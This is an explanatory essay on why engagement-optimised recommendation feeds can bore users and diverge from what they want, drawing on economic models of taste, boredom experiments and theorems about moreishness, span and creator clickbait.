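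Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* points out that an apparently identical guide to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had been circulating on Chinese websites since January 2021. The TikTok document is good evidence that engineers at a leading company thought repetition made people bored and that boredom was a reason they left. But it contains proposals and a simplified formula, and the published accounts include no measurements of whether the remedies made anyone less bored.

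### Staleness over years

A daily limit on cooking clips does little for someone who has tired of them after six years of watching. Samsun Knight models this slower kind of tiring. The full version, *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, appeared in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026.

Knight starts from an idea that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988. They treated past experience of a good as a kind of capital, now called *consumption capital*, which makes the good more enjoyable in future. For example, a person who has heard a lot of jazz can hear things in a new jazz record that a newcomer misses. In Becker and Murphy's account, more familiarity is always better. Knight changes this so that enjoyment rises with familiarity, peaks, and then falls as the style goes stale.

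Suppose a listener's enjoyment of any good style of music is 2 when the style is new to her, 8 when she knows it well, and 4 when she has heard far too much of it. She has been playing indie rock for years, so it now gives her 4. She has hardly heard any jazz, so jazz gives her 2. A recommender that optimises for her reaction tonight will correctly choose indie rock. But if it played jazz often enough for her to get used to it, her enjoyment of jazz would rise to 8, and her enjoyment of indie rock would recover in the meantime.

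Knight describes two ways for a platform to miss this opportunity. One is to understand how familiarity works but plan over too short a period. Companies usually test ranking changes for weeks or months, while a taste for a genre can take years to form. A test of recommending jazz to new listeners would show only a loss in the early weeks and end before the gain arrived.

A platform may also mistake familiarity for quality. If a listener responds weakly to jazz, it may conclude that jazz is bad, or at least bad for her, when she only needed more time with it. It may also attribute her decent response to indie rock entirely to the music, although some of that response comes from years of exposure that the platform itself supplied. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reproduced this second mistake in a simulation with a single assumption, that people come to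 like what they see often. Engagement rose through exposure alone, so the paper raises the question of whether engagement is a valid measure for users whose preferences change.

In Knight's model, a platform that mistakes familiarity for quality still makes accurate predictions, so engineers see no failures to investigate. The platform predicts a lukewarm response to jazz and rarely plays it, so the listener never gets used to it and her response stays lukewarm. It predicts a slightly better response to indie rock, and that prediction is also correct. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which someone's beliefs fit everything they observe, but only because acting on those beliefs prevents them from observing anything else. Collecting more data of the same kind would therefore not correct the platform's mistake.

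Dolan reports a variant that Knight calls "straddling". The system shows a good item so often that users get sick of it, and shows a mediocre one just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre. It alternates between the two and never gets data showing that a long rest would restore the good one's appeal.

The listener might fall into a similar trap without the platform's help. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a theory in which a consumer must learn her own preferences and can learn only from what she has consumed. Some patterns of consumption teach her what she likes, while others let a mistaken belief persist. If she wrongly thinks she dislikes jazz and has only heard it in lifts, she won't find evidence against that belief in her memory or the platform's records. In this theory, the provider chooses what she encounters and may gain from either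 slowing down or speeding up her learning.

### Why some error can help

Knight also simulated the model on a computer, averaging the results of 1,000 trials. The platform that treated familiarity as quality gradually stopped trying anything new. The platform that accounted for familiarity but did not plan far enough ahead explored too little, and its simulated users went through long stale periods.

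Adding a moderate amount of random error to the platform's predictions made users better off in the long run. In the example of the jazz newcomer, indie rock is worth 4 to her tonight and jazz is worth 2, so a platform with perfect information plays indie rock every time. If its estimates are off by a point or two, it will occasionally rate jazz higher and play some. She enjoys that evening a little less, but she gets a break from indie rock and moves a step closer to enjoying jazz. If the errors are very large, the estimates contain almost no information, and the platform plays her a lot of music she would never come to enjoy. Long-run welfare therefore rises with error up to a point and then falls.

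The benefit was clearer in simulations with three or more items. According to Knight, a large catalogue can make the trap worse, because the platform has enough familiar material to rotate efficiently through a narrow set while better but unfamiliar work stays undiscovered. This weakens the case for simple rotation as a remedy. A feed could alternate five kinds of indie rock without tiring the listener on any given evening, and the listener could still tire of the whole style over several years.

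Random error helps in the model only because the platform does not explore deliberately. Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a service could introduce variety on purpose. It could pick the unfamiliar styles this listener is most likely to come to like, whereas an inaccurate ranker picks them at random. Knight similarly advises platforms to judge recommendations over longer periods, track how familiar each user already is with a style, and explore more than short tests would justify.

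### How well the theory fits real services

Knight's model used no data on real users, so only illustrations connect it to actual services, and these are suggestive at best. One is Marvel fatigue. In 2025, for the first time since 2011, no superhero film took more than $700 million worldwide. Audiences may have been tired of the genre, but weaker films or stronger competition could produce the same result. Any such fatigue also arose without a personalised feed.

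The hip-hop example has a similar problem. Knight imagines an algorithm in 1978 that tests early hip-hop on disco and funk listeners, sees low engagement and drops it. But human gatekeepers behaved much like that algorithm. By Knight's account, black radio stations were reluctant to play hip-hop for years even after "Rapper's Delight" showed in 1979 that it could sell, and the genre took two decades to become the best-selling music in the United States. It survived because people could hear it at parties and on records that no single gatekeeper controlled. A fair test would therefore compare algorithms with real editors and disc jockeys, who also have short horizons.

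Knight proposes roughly that. If the theory is right, services that optimise for short-term engagement should give narrower recommendations and bore people faster than human curators do. Researchers could compare algorithmic playlists with curated ones, or check streaming records for faster burnout after precise targeting arrived. The most direct test would be an experiment lasting years, which companies have little reason to fund.

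Some industry evidence seems to conflict with the idea that better prediction narrows choices. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users, in which a more advanced recommender increased engagement and moved viewing away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Knight could still be right, because viewing can spread across more titles in total while each viewer keeps watching familiar things. But the experiment does show that a cruder recommender is biased towards titles that are already popular, and that better prediction reduces this bias.

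Companies can also choose to measure discovery. In August 2026 Spotify's researchers described GLIDE, a podcast recommender built on a generative model that combines a listener's established tastes with their current situation. In Spotify's tests on millions of users, people discovered up to 14.3% more new shows, and home-screen listening outside their usual habits rose by up to 5.4%, according to Salvador. Spotify has also tested systems that use early signals to predict whether someone will still be following a newly discovered podcast two months later. Two months is a far better horizon than a single click and would be long enough for most satiation of the kind that Liu and colleagues model, but it is still short for a taste that takes years to form.

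### The cost of too much novelty

Even if a little exploration helps, a lot may not. Users may dislike unfamiliar items, and people who open an app to relax may not want to take that risk many times in one evening. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) calls the limit *exploration saturation*. A user reaches it when showing her more varied or unfamiliar items no longer makes the feed more useful to her, and may make it less so.

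They looked for this point in two public datasets, one with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people and the other with 19 million music plays by 1,000 listeners. They ran four standard recommenders on the records, from a simple list of popular items to neural networks, and measured how varied each set of recommendations was. Then they checked how often the recommendations included the item the person chose next.

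More variety often didn't improve results, and sometimes made them worse. On the music data, one conventional recommender did steadily worse as its suggestions became more varied, while a neural one improved at first and then levelled off. Variety made less difference on the film data. More variety stopped helping at a lower level for people with short histories than for people with long ones, which suggests that a platform should not give everyone the same amount.

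This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people in the records never saw the recommendations. The test measures whether a system could predict what somebody chose years ago under other circumstances. A varied list will predict less well for a person with steady habits. If the system suggested jazz to a rock fan who would have come to love it, the suggestion would count as a miss. The results do show that variety has a short-term drawback, since a more varied list leaves less room for safe choices. They don't show whether variety is worth that drawback in Knight's sense. The finding about short histories may also simply reflect that any recommender makes poorer guesses about people it has little data on.

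Distance from what a person already knows probably matters as much as quantity. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) derives from five axioms that curiosity peaks when this distance is intermediate. An item with no novelty arouses no curiosity, and neither does an extremely remote one. The best distance is greater for someone whose recent choices were adventurous. Recent choices count for more than old ones, so choosing the same items in a different order can change what a person is ready for next. On this account, a feed could take a listener from indie rock to free jazz in moderate steps, where a single leap would have put her off.

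### Which kinds of tiring better prediction can fix

Repetition within a session or a week is the easiest problem for a feed to prevent. The Kuaishou users each watched hundreds of clips a day, so a single week gave thousands of chances to see how each person reacts to the third or tenth similar clip. A transformer that takes a user's recent history as input, like the one X uses, could learn such patterns without anyone writing a rule for them. It would have to predict each reaction based on what else is on the screen. X's main score does not do this, but Instagram's newer ranking of whole sequences can. Companies also have good reason to fix this problem, because people who are sick of a topic close the app and the loss quickly appears in the company's figures.

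Boredom that develops over years is harder to prevent because each person supplies so little evidence. A listener might go from indifference to love to weariness with a genre once in a decade. Other people's histories could partly make up for this. If thousands of rock fans came to enjoy jazz after hearing forty tracks, a system with long enough records could predict that the next rock fan would too. But this only works if somebody played those fans the forty tracks, and if the company trains its model to predict enjoyment next year rather than the reaction tonight. Predicting tonight's reaction more accurately would not help the listener develop new tastes.

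Better prediction can do even less for a person with few interests. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a feed can give people a break from one type of content only by showing them another, which doesn't help someone who likes nothing else. That person would need new interests, so the problem is again one of exploration.

Viewers may also tire in a way that rearranging the feed can't fix. Liu and colleagues model satiation separately for each type of content, so in their model a viewer recovers fully from cooking clips while watching football clips. But if she is tired of short videos in general, the football clips give her no rest. Rapid changes of subject may even make her more tired of them, given Tam and Inzlicht's finding that skipping between videos leaves people more bored. Liu and colleagues note that their model could include the option of recommending nothing, with a reward of zero.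 A system that maximised the viewer's enjoyment would choose this option whenever the reward from everything else had fallen below zero. An endless feed doesn't have this option, so when she would enjoy none of the available clips, it still shows her the one she would dislike least.

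## Why people can be bored and keep scrolling

Many people keep swiping even when they would enjoy none of the available clips and could put the phone down. Psychologists who study boredom explain it in terms of attention. Their explanation implies that a feed could improve and still leave its users more bored.

### Boredom as a gap

Tam, van Tilburg and colleagues, in *Attention Drifting in and out*, trace boredom to a gap between how engaged someone is and how engaged they want to be. Actual engagement is how much an activity occupies their attention, which researchers can measure by adding a second task and seeing how much their performance suffers. Desired engagement depends on the person and the circumstances. Doodling may be enough for someone in a meeting they can't leave, but not at home, where they have plenty of entertainment to choose from.

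Tam and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to entertain themselves with only their thoughts. Those in a room full of things to do were more bored than those in an empty room. They attribute this to the objects raising people's desired level of engagement while the actual level stayed low.

Suppose a feed holds a viewer's attention at 6 on a scale of 10, and she wants 7, leaving a gap of 1. The company then improves its ranking, and the feed holds her attention at 8. If she still wants 7, the gap has closed. But if months of well-chosen clips have led her to expect 10, the gap is now 2, and she is more bored than before even though the feed has improved.

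It is uncertain whether real feeds raise the desired level of engagement this way. Trudel, Risko and colleagues argue in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* that people keep engagement within a desired range, much as the body does with temperature, but that experience can raise this range. Someone whose range has risen finds fewer activities engaging enough, gets bored more often and looks for stronger stimulation. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test, mainly to explain why some people are chronically prone to boredom, and present no data on feeds. If it does apply to feeds, rotating topics would not help much, because a higher range would make everything duller, including life away from the phone.

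Too much stimulation can also be boring. Trudel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a simulated air-traffic-control task most boring when it was very easy or very hard. A rapid run of unrelated clips might become boring for the same reason, if the viewer stops trying to make sense of them.

Psychologists disagree about whether people can be bored by something that holds their attention. In *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), Westgate and Wilson argue that lack of attention and lack of meaning each cause boredom independently, so a person can be absorbed in something pointless and still be bored. Tam and colleagues think it is probably impossible to be bored while adequately engaged. They argue that pointless activities are boring because people become less willing to attend to them, and note that when Westgate and Wilson varied how meaningful a task was, participants'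 difficulty in paying attention changed too. If Westgate and Wilson are right, a feed could hold a viewer's full attention and still bore her.

### Seven experiments on switching

Tam and Inzlicht tested whether boredom makes people switch between videos, and whether switching relieves it. In seven studies run in 2024 or earlier, a total of 1,223 participants rated their boredom from 1 to 7.

In Study 1, 140 American adults spent ten minutes watching a set of dull videos and ten watching a set of interesting ones, and could skip whenever they liked. The median participant skipped eight times in the dull set and four times in the interesting one. They also jumped around within the dull videos more often.

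In Study 2, 231 students in Toronto imagined watching videos with and without the freedom to skip. They predicted boredom of 4.59 if they had to watch straight through and 3.56 if they could skip. Most of them (81%) preferred to be able to skip.

The other five studies compared experiences like these for real. Each participant tried both conditions, in an order that varied from person to person.

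- In Study 3, students watched a ten-minute documentary that they could not skip, and spent ten minutes with seven five-minute documentaries that they could skip between.
- In Study 4, they watched ten minutes of documentary with the controls locked, and spent ten minutes with a fifty-minute documentary in which they could jump around.
- In Study 5, they picked one YouTube video and watched it without skipping, and spent ten minutes on YouTube as they normally would.
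- Study 6 repeated the design of Study 3 with online articles, and Study 7 repeated it with more videos. Both recruited American adults online instead of students.

| Study | Participants | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Between videos | 159 | 3.26 | 3.72 | 0.25 |
| 4. Within a video | 166 | 3.02 | 3.47 | 0.23 |
| 5. YouTube | 174 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 0.16 |
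| 6. Articles | 178 | 2.57 | 2.58 | 0.01 |
| 7. Between videos, online sample | 175 | 2.38 | 2.40 | 0.01 |

The effect size *d* is the average difference divided by a measure of how much that difference varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small. The students in Studies 3 and 4 were therefore slightly more bored when they had the freedom that students in Study 2 had expected to help. They were also less satisfied, paid less attention and found the viewing less meaningful. But average boredom was below the midpoint of the scale in every condition.

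Study 5 comes closest to a real feed because YouTube was personalising what the students saw, but its result is weaker than those of Studies 3 and 4. The difference in boredom was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis that included ratings from other points in the session, and satisfaction, attention and meaning did not differ. Students also took as long as they liked to choose the single video, about two minutes on average, before the ten minutes began. When they used YouTube normally, time spent searching counted towards the ten minutes. Some of the extra boredom may therefore have come from looking for something to watch, which is mostly unnecessary in a feed that plays the next clip automatically.

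In Studies 6 and 7, switching made no difference to boredom on average, but people were more bored in whichever condition came second. In Study 7, those who began with the single video rated their boredom at 2.04, and then at 2.51 when they could switch. Those who began with switching went from 2.30 to 2.69 when they had to watch one video.

People may have grown more bored as the study went on. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that browsing may instead have raised the level of engagement people wanted, so that a single video seemed inadequate afterwards. Participants in Study 7 did feel more strongly that they were missing other videos when they could switch (3.71 out of 7) than when they could not (3.18). If this explanation is right, the desired level of engagement can rise within ten minutes.

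Comparing only the first condition each person experienced avoids the problem of order. In Study 6, this comparison showed that switching was more boring, at 2.63 against 2.13. Switching was also more boring in Study 7, but the difference could easily be chance, and Tam and Inzlicht calculate that detecting an effect of that size would take 872 people.

The experiments also probably exaggerate the harm of switching in a feed. Tam and Inzlicht chose videos that were about equally interesting, so that any difference in boredom would come from the switching itself. This meant that people who skipped could rarely expect to find anything better, which is what a recommender is built to provide. None of the studies compared a personalised feed with an unpersonalised one, or used an endless stream of clips lasting a few seconds each. The sessions were also short, and ten minutes of swiping might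 be a relief to someone who would be bored after an hour.

There is stronger evidence that bored people switch than that switching makes people bored. Switching made students watching videos slightly more bored, but this effect did not clearly extend to older people or to reading.

### Phones and boredom in daily life

Dora, van Hooff and colleagues (2021), in *Fatigue, boredom and objectively measured smartphone use at work*, asked 83 PhD candidates to report their boredom every hour at work while an app logged their phone use. They were more likely to pick up the phone when they were more bored, but they did not use it for longer. They also reported more boredom after using it, which surprised the researchers. Tam and Inzlicht cite a similar result for Twitter, where use was associated with a rise in the same person's boredom.

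Following the same people over time rules out the explanation that some people are both bored and fond of their phones, but it does not show that the phone caused the boredom. Suppose a student whose afternoon is getting steadily duller picks up her phone at three because she is bored, and by four she is more bored. The phone may have increased her boredom, had no effect, or slowed its rise. The hourly reports also do not show what bored her. She might have enjoyed every clip and then found her thesis duller by comparison, which would fit the idea of a raised bar but would not mean that the feed was boring.

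However, *Effect of task nature during short digital deprivation on time perception* cites research in which phone use reduced boredom, especially when people were mentally involved in entertainment, seeking information or socialising. Absorbed use and restless use may well have different effects, but total screen time doesn't distinguish between them.

Boredom also leads to heavy use. *The development of the Metacognitions About Boredom Scale (MABS)* describes studies, some of which followed people over time, in which people more prone to boredom were also more prone to problematic use of the internet and social media. Phones could also cause boredom, with each feeding the other, but heavy scrolling and boredom would be correlated even if scrolling did not cause boredom.

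The long-term trend is even harder to interpret. Tam and Inzlicht cite nationally representative surveys and a birth-cohort analysis that show boredom rising among young people between 2008 and 2020. According to 10 Play, an Australian broadcaster's website, the American research covered 100,000 adolescents and found a significant rise from 2011, especially among girls. Boredom among Chinese students rose by 14% between 2009 and 2020.

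Smartphones and social media spread during the same years, but young people's lives also changed in many other ways. The American rise in boredom began several years before TikTok existed, so short-video feeds cannot have started it. The surveys are evidence against the prediction that easy access to endless entertainment would make boredom rare.

### Wanting the next clip without enjoying this one

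*The Paradox of Boredom Economy* presents it as a paradox that people stay on social media even though it is boring and boredom should make them disengage. The paper concludes that people knowingly put up with the boredom because the search for something worthwhile occupies them more than any particular post does. Leaving also feels riskier than staying, since whatever they did instead might disappoint them too.

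The paper assumes that most social media content is boring, but the explanation can work without that premise. Boredom makes a person want to leave what she is watching, and the easiest way to do that on a feed is to swipe to the next clip, which keeps her in the app. In Study 5, 70% of the students who explained why they changed videos gave reasons related to boredom.

It can be reasonable to keep scrolling while bored. Suppose a viewer gains 10 units of value from an excellent clip and loses 1 in wasted time on a dull one, and one clip in ten is excellent. Over ten clips she gains 10 and loses 9, so continuing is just worthwhile, although nine of the ten bore her. Now suppose that late in the evening only one clip in twenty is excellent. Over twenty clips she gains 10 and loses 19. If she still expects one in ten, she will keep going at a loss, and because good clips arrive unpredictably,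 she cannot easily tell from a long dull run that the odds have changed.

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. In experiments by Kent Berridge and others, rats with almost no dopamine in parts of the brain stopped seeking food but still showed signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. *The Paradox of Boredom Economy* cites experiments on people in which something that had once brought a reward kept drawing their attention after the reward had become irrelevant. Similarly, a viewer could still feel drawn to the next clip after she has stopped enjoying them, because the pull depends on what she learned to expect from earlier clips.

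Tam and colleagues suggest that if people habitually reach for their phones when bored, a slight drop in engagement can come to trigger the habit before they are really bored. People could then keep returning to a feed that usually disappoints them, as long as it relieved their boredom in the past.

Popular accounts often treat dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical, though the rat experiments suggest that it has more to do with wanting. In DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026), the psychiatrist Anna Lembke says that repeated overstimulation makes the brain less sensitive to reward, so that people need more videos "just to feel normal". But the same report covers a review of 42 studies of short-video platforms, with nearly 30,000 participants. Its lead author, Marlene Ebster, told DW that there is still not enough evidence to conclude that these platforms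 cause "extreme dopamine effects". The studies repeatedly linked short videos to attention difficulties, anxiety and addiction-like patterns of use, but this does not show what happens to dopamine receptors. There is much better evidence that wanting and liking are separate than that a feed wears out the brain's capacity for pleasure.

A viewer may therefore have been bored even during a long session, and boredom may have lengthened it if each dull clip sent her looking for a better one. The number of skips is a somewhat better sign of boredom, since participants in Study 1 skipped more when the videos were dull. But people also skip when they are happily choosing among good options. In that study, the number of skips ranged from 1 to 56 for both the dull and the interesting videos.

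## Why engagement can differ from what users want

The woman who opened a video app at eleven wanted to sleep, but at each swipe she also wanted to see the next clip. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use a mathematical model of people in this position to argue that even a well-meaning company could misread her ninety-minute session.

### Two selves and one session

In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of the viewer's choices. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the items she will watch on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the viewer's welfare.

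Four numbers describe her situation:

- *Value* (v) is the average benefit of an item to her reflective self while she is still interested.
- *Span* (q) is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self is still interested. Once that interest ends, further items in the session are worth nothing to her.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self and carries her on to the next. The British call food "moreish" when it is hard to stop eating.
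- The *outside option* (W) is what she would gain by spending the time on something else, such as sleep.

While she is interested, she gains v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she loses W per item until one fails to tempt her, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two phases gives her expected session length, E[T], and the expected benefit to her reflective self, E[S]:

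E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If E[S] would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The platform observes T but never S.

If v is 3, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, her interest lasts for five clips on average, each worth 2 more than the alternative. She then watches one more clip on impulse, which is worth 1 less than the alternative. In total, she watches six clips and gains 9. The company tests four changes to this feed, and each one lengthens the average session to nine clips.

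| Feed | v | q | p | Clips watched, E[T] | Benefit, E[S] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Harder to stop watching | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Harder to stop watching, but better | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 11 |
| Slower to get to the point | 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

Making the clips harder to stop watching reduces the viewer's benefit by a third, because she now sits through four clips she doesn't want instead of one. Making them interesting for longer raises her benefit by two thirds. A company that judged by session length would rate all four changes equally.

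She is better off with the clips that are better but harder to stop watching, although she still wastes four clips per session. Moreishness is therefore not always bad for her overall, since what tempts people is often enjoyable too. The slower feed resembles an example in an earlier version of the paper, in which Kleinberg and colleagues imagine someone looking for a video on how to pair AirPods with a phone. One good video would answer her question in a minute. A string of poor ones would keep her watching longer and serve her worse, even if none of them appealed to impulse.

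### Chips, salad and the two theorems

Kleinberg and colleagues think that the effect of optimising online content for engagement depends on the content, as it does with food. If a cook keeps adjusting a salad until guests eat more of it, the result will probably be a tastier salad. A snack company that does the same with chips may make something people can't stop eating and wish they hadn't started. They suggest that celebrity gossip might be like chips and educational science videos like salad, though this differs from person to person. Unlike a restaurant, which knows what is in its food, a platform does not observe how much good a video does.

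The harm can also build up unnoticed. Suppose only the original feed's moreishness increases. At a p of 0.9, the viewer watches 14 clips and gains 1. At about 0.91, she watches 15 and gains nothing. Above that, she stops opening the app. The company would see her sessions get steadily longer, then suddenly lose one of its heaviest users. If it had chosen the p that gave the longest sessions, it would have chosen the point where the feed was worth nothing to her.

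Kleinberg and colleagues' first main theorem applies to any set of content a platform can choose from. If the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. Session length depends only on moreishness and span, so if the engaging content is no more moreish, its sessions can only be longer because its span is longer. Its value must then be lower, because otherwise the user would be better off with it than with the best content, which is impossible.

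Their second theorem gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless. Suppose no available content has a moreishness above α, and all of it has a value within β of some typical value v₀. Then the user loses at most

2β × E[T] + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best available feed, where E[T] is her session length on that best feed. If α and β are both 0.1, v₀ is 3 and the session is six clips long, she loses at most about 1.5 out of a possible benefit of roughly 12. If some content has a moreishness of 0.9, the limit on her loss rises to about 29, which is more than she could gain from the feed in the first place and so guarantees nothing.

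According to the theorems, whether engagement differs from what users want depends on the content a platform has available. The theorems can't be used to determine whether it does for any actual feed, because nobody observes p, q and v directly.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Suppose two feeds both have a v of 4 and a W of 1. One has a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5, and the other has a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.8. Sessions average six clips on both feeds, and any given length is equally likely on both, because span and moreishness affect session length in exactly the same way. A company therefore couldn't tell the feeds apart by session length, however many sessions it recorded. But the viewer gains an average of 14 from a session on the feed with the longer span, and only 2 from a session on the other.

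Real platforms also record clicks, likes and skips, but many of these are quick reactions too. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data collected in very large volumes disproportionately reflects fast, emotional responses, so algorithms trained on it learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several signals that could distinguish the cases. The most direct is a survey asking people how much time they want to spend on the platform. The difference between their answers and the time they actually spend indicates moreishness. The viewer wants five clips on either feed, but she watches six on the original and nine on the one that is harder to stop watching. Surveys after individual sessions can also help. In the model, once sessions are long enough, satisfaction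 falls with session length if moreishness exceeds span, and eventually rises if span exceeds moreishness.

Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so a platform might use them to find out which kind of content it has and then decide how much to trust engagement. Eliminating regretted time would be a poor goal in itself, because people who never open the app have no regretted time either.

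The number of people who open the feed is another signal. Suppose users differ in how much they value what else they could be doing. The original feed is worth opening for anyone whose outside option is worth less than 2.5 per clip, but the feed that is harder to stop watching is worth opening only for those whose outside option is worth less than about 1.7. The change would drive away everyone in between and lengthen the sessions of everyone who remained, so a company that looked only at average session length would think the change had succeeded.

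Users' responses to changes in the app's design can also help show whether they are watching on impulse. A reminder to take a break gives the reflective self a chance to end the session. If every tenth item on the feed with a moreishness of 0.9 were a break, with no value, no moreishness and no effect on the viewer's interest, her sessions would shorten from 14 items to about 10 and her benefit would rise from 1 to about 5. If many users leave as soon as they see a break, they were probably there on impulse. Similarly, if automatic playback increases the viewing of gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences hold only if the designer is right about how breaks and automatic playback affect people.

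Replacing autoplay with a menu may not solve the problem. Having to choose interrupts the impulse to carry on, but each thumbnail is a new temptation. If each has a 20% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, a menu of five has a 67% chance that at least one will. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the menu that maximises engagement tends to be larger than the one that is best for the user, although it can be smaller.

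Users could also try to correct the platform by refusing what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this takes when a user's reflective self decides whether to start something and the impulsive self determines how long it lasts. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose she listens to ten tracks on average when she starts the singer's songs and four when she starts calm music. To make calm music the better choice for an engagement-driven service, she must accept the singer's songs less than 40% of the time they are offered.

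With each refusal, she gives up a little enjoyment now and benefits only through later recommendations. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm this way, while for everyone else the algorithm's goal prevails. Users may need to look quite far ahead. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for the user, substantially reduces the foresight needed, because she can then express disinterest without giving up the music.

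### How creators respond to engagement ranking

The discussion so far has treated content as fixed, but creators change what they make to suit the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to be recommended and can put effort into quality, into gaming tricks such as clickbait, or into both. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users dislike the tricks and will not consume an item that leaves them worse off than doing something else.

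In a simple model, an item's engagement is its quality plus its tricks, and its benefit to the user is 1 plus its quality minus its tricks. An item with a quality of 1 and no tricks has an engagement of 1 and a benefit of 2. Adding two units of tricks raises its engagement to 3 and reduces its benefit to 0, the lowest level the user will accept. A platform that ranks by engagement places the version with tricks higher.

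A creator who adds a third unit of tricks must raise quality to 2, or the user will refuse the item. Immorlica and colleagues therefore find that, when users are equally tolerant of tricks and tricks take effort or money to add, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as items with fewer. The model thus predicts good videos with irritating thumbnails.

The researchers looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using a tweet's anger as a measure of tricks and its number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the correlation was weak (0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). Likes are also a form of engagement, and people may like an angry tweet because they share the anger. The result is therefore consistent with the model but not a very strong test of it.

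In this model, if users are all alike and tricks take no effort, ranking by engagement gives users content of the same average quality as ranking by quality directly. Every creator uses as many tricks as users will tolerate, so tricks give nobody an advantage and creators have to compete on quality. When tricks take effort, creators put less effort into quality, and quality falls. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula, as X has done, may improve quality because creators no longer have to work out how to game it.

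This depends on users being alike. If they fall into several groups with very different tolerance for tricks, each creator can realistically win only one group and has less reason to invest. In one example with ten such groups, average quality is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. Quality ranking can then produce more engagement than engagement ranking, so a company funded by advertising might prefer quality ranking if it could measure quality.

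High-quality content may still not benefit users. When users are alike and would get something from even the most basic content, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. If clickbait takes no effort to add, creators add it until the user's benefit reaches zero. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to add clickbait or quality, so in the simple version above the user gets a benefit of 1 from the most basic content.

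That comparison is weaker evidence against engagement ranking than it sounds, because "random" in this model means random among items the user would accept, which already requires a good deal of prediction. The comparison also assumes that effortless content is worth having. Immorlica and colleagues also construct cases with two kinds of user, not too different, in which engagement ranking beats random recommendation. A more robust point, which their model shares with the two-selves model, is that whoever maximises engagement, whether platform or creator, has a reason to keep raising it until users are barely willing to stay.

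### Whether the reflective self should have the last word

Both arguments depend on there being something the user really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues take this to be what the user wants on reflection, but some economists doubt that people have such settled preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise other economists for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what a person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

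One of their examples is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. A version of Joe with unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts might not settle which is better for him overall. If they didn't, he could follow the display, as Joe does, without making an error, and there would be no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

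Much of what people do on a feed may not reflect any deeper preference. If someone has no deeper view about whether to watch a football clip or a cooking clip, a platform that claims to serve her true preference is making one up. But Infante and colleagues accept that a model of two selves may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. By the same reasoning, it suits a viewer who repeatedly resolves to stop at eleven and fails. The objection that people may lack true preferences therefore works against the idea that every choice has a right answer, but it largely fails against complaints from people who have tried to cut down.

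*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for underlying preferences on the basis of structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than how well she reasons. On that view, a platform could notice that a viewer's late-night scrolling conflicts with her own plans without assuming that she has a perfectly rational inner self.

Engagement measures such as watch time also can't reveal a viewer's preference if she has no settled one. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) make a similar complaint about recommender research in general. They say researchers justify their systems on the grounds that they satisfy preferences, but have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

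A more practical worry is that reflective answers can be aspirational. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, contrasts the music people say they like with what they play. People also say they want independent bookshops in the town centre, but order their books online until the shops close. Stafford thinks it is only partly right to trust behaviour over words.

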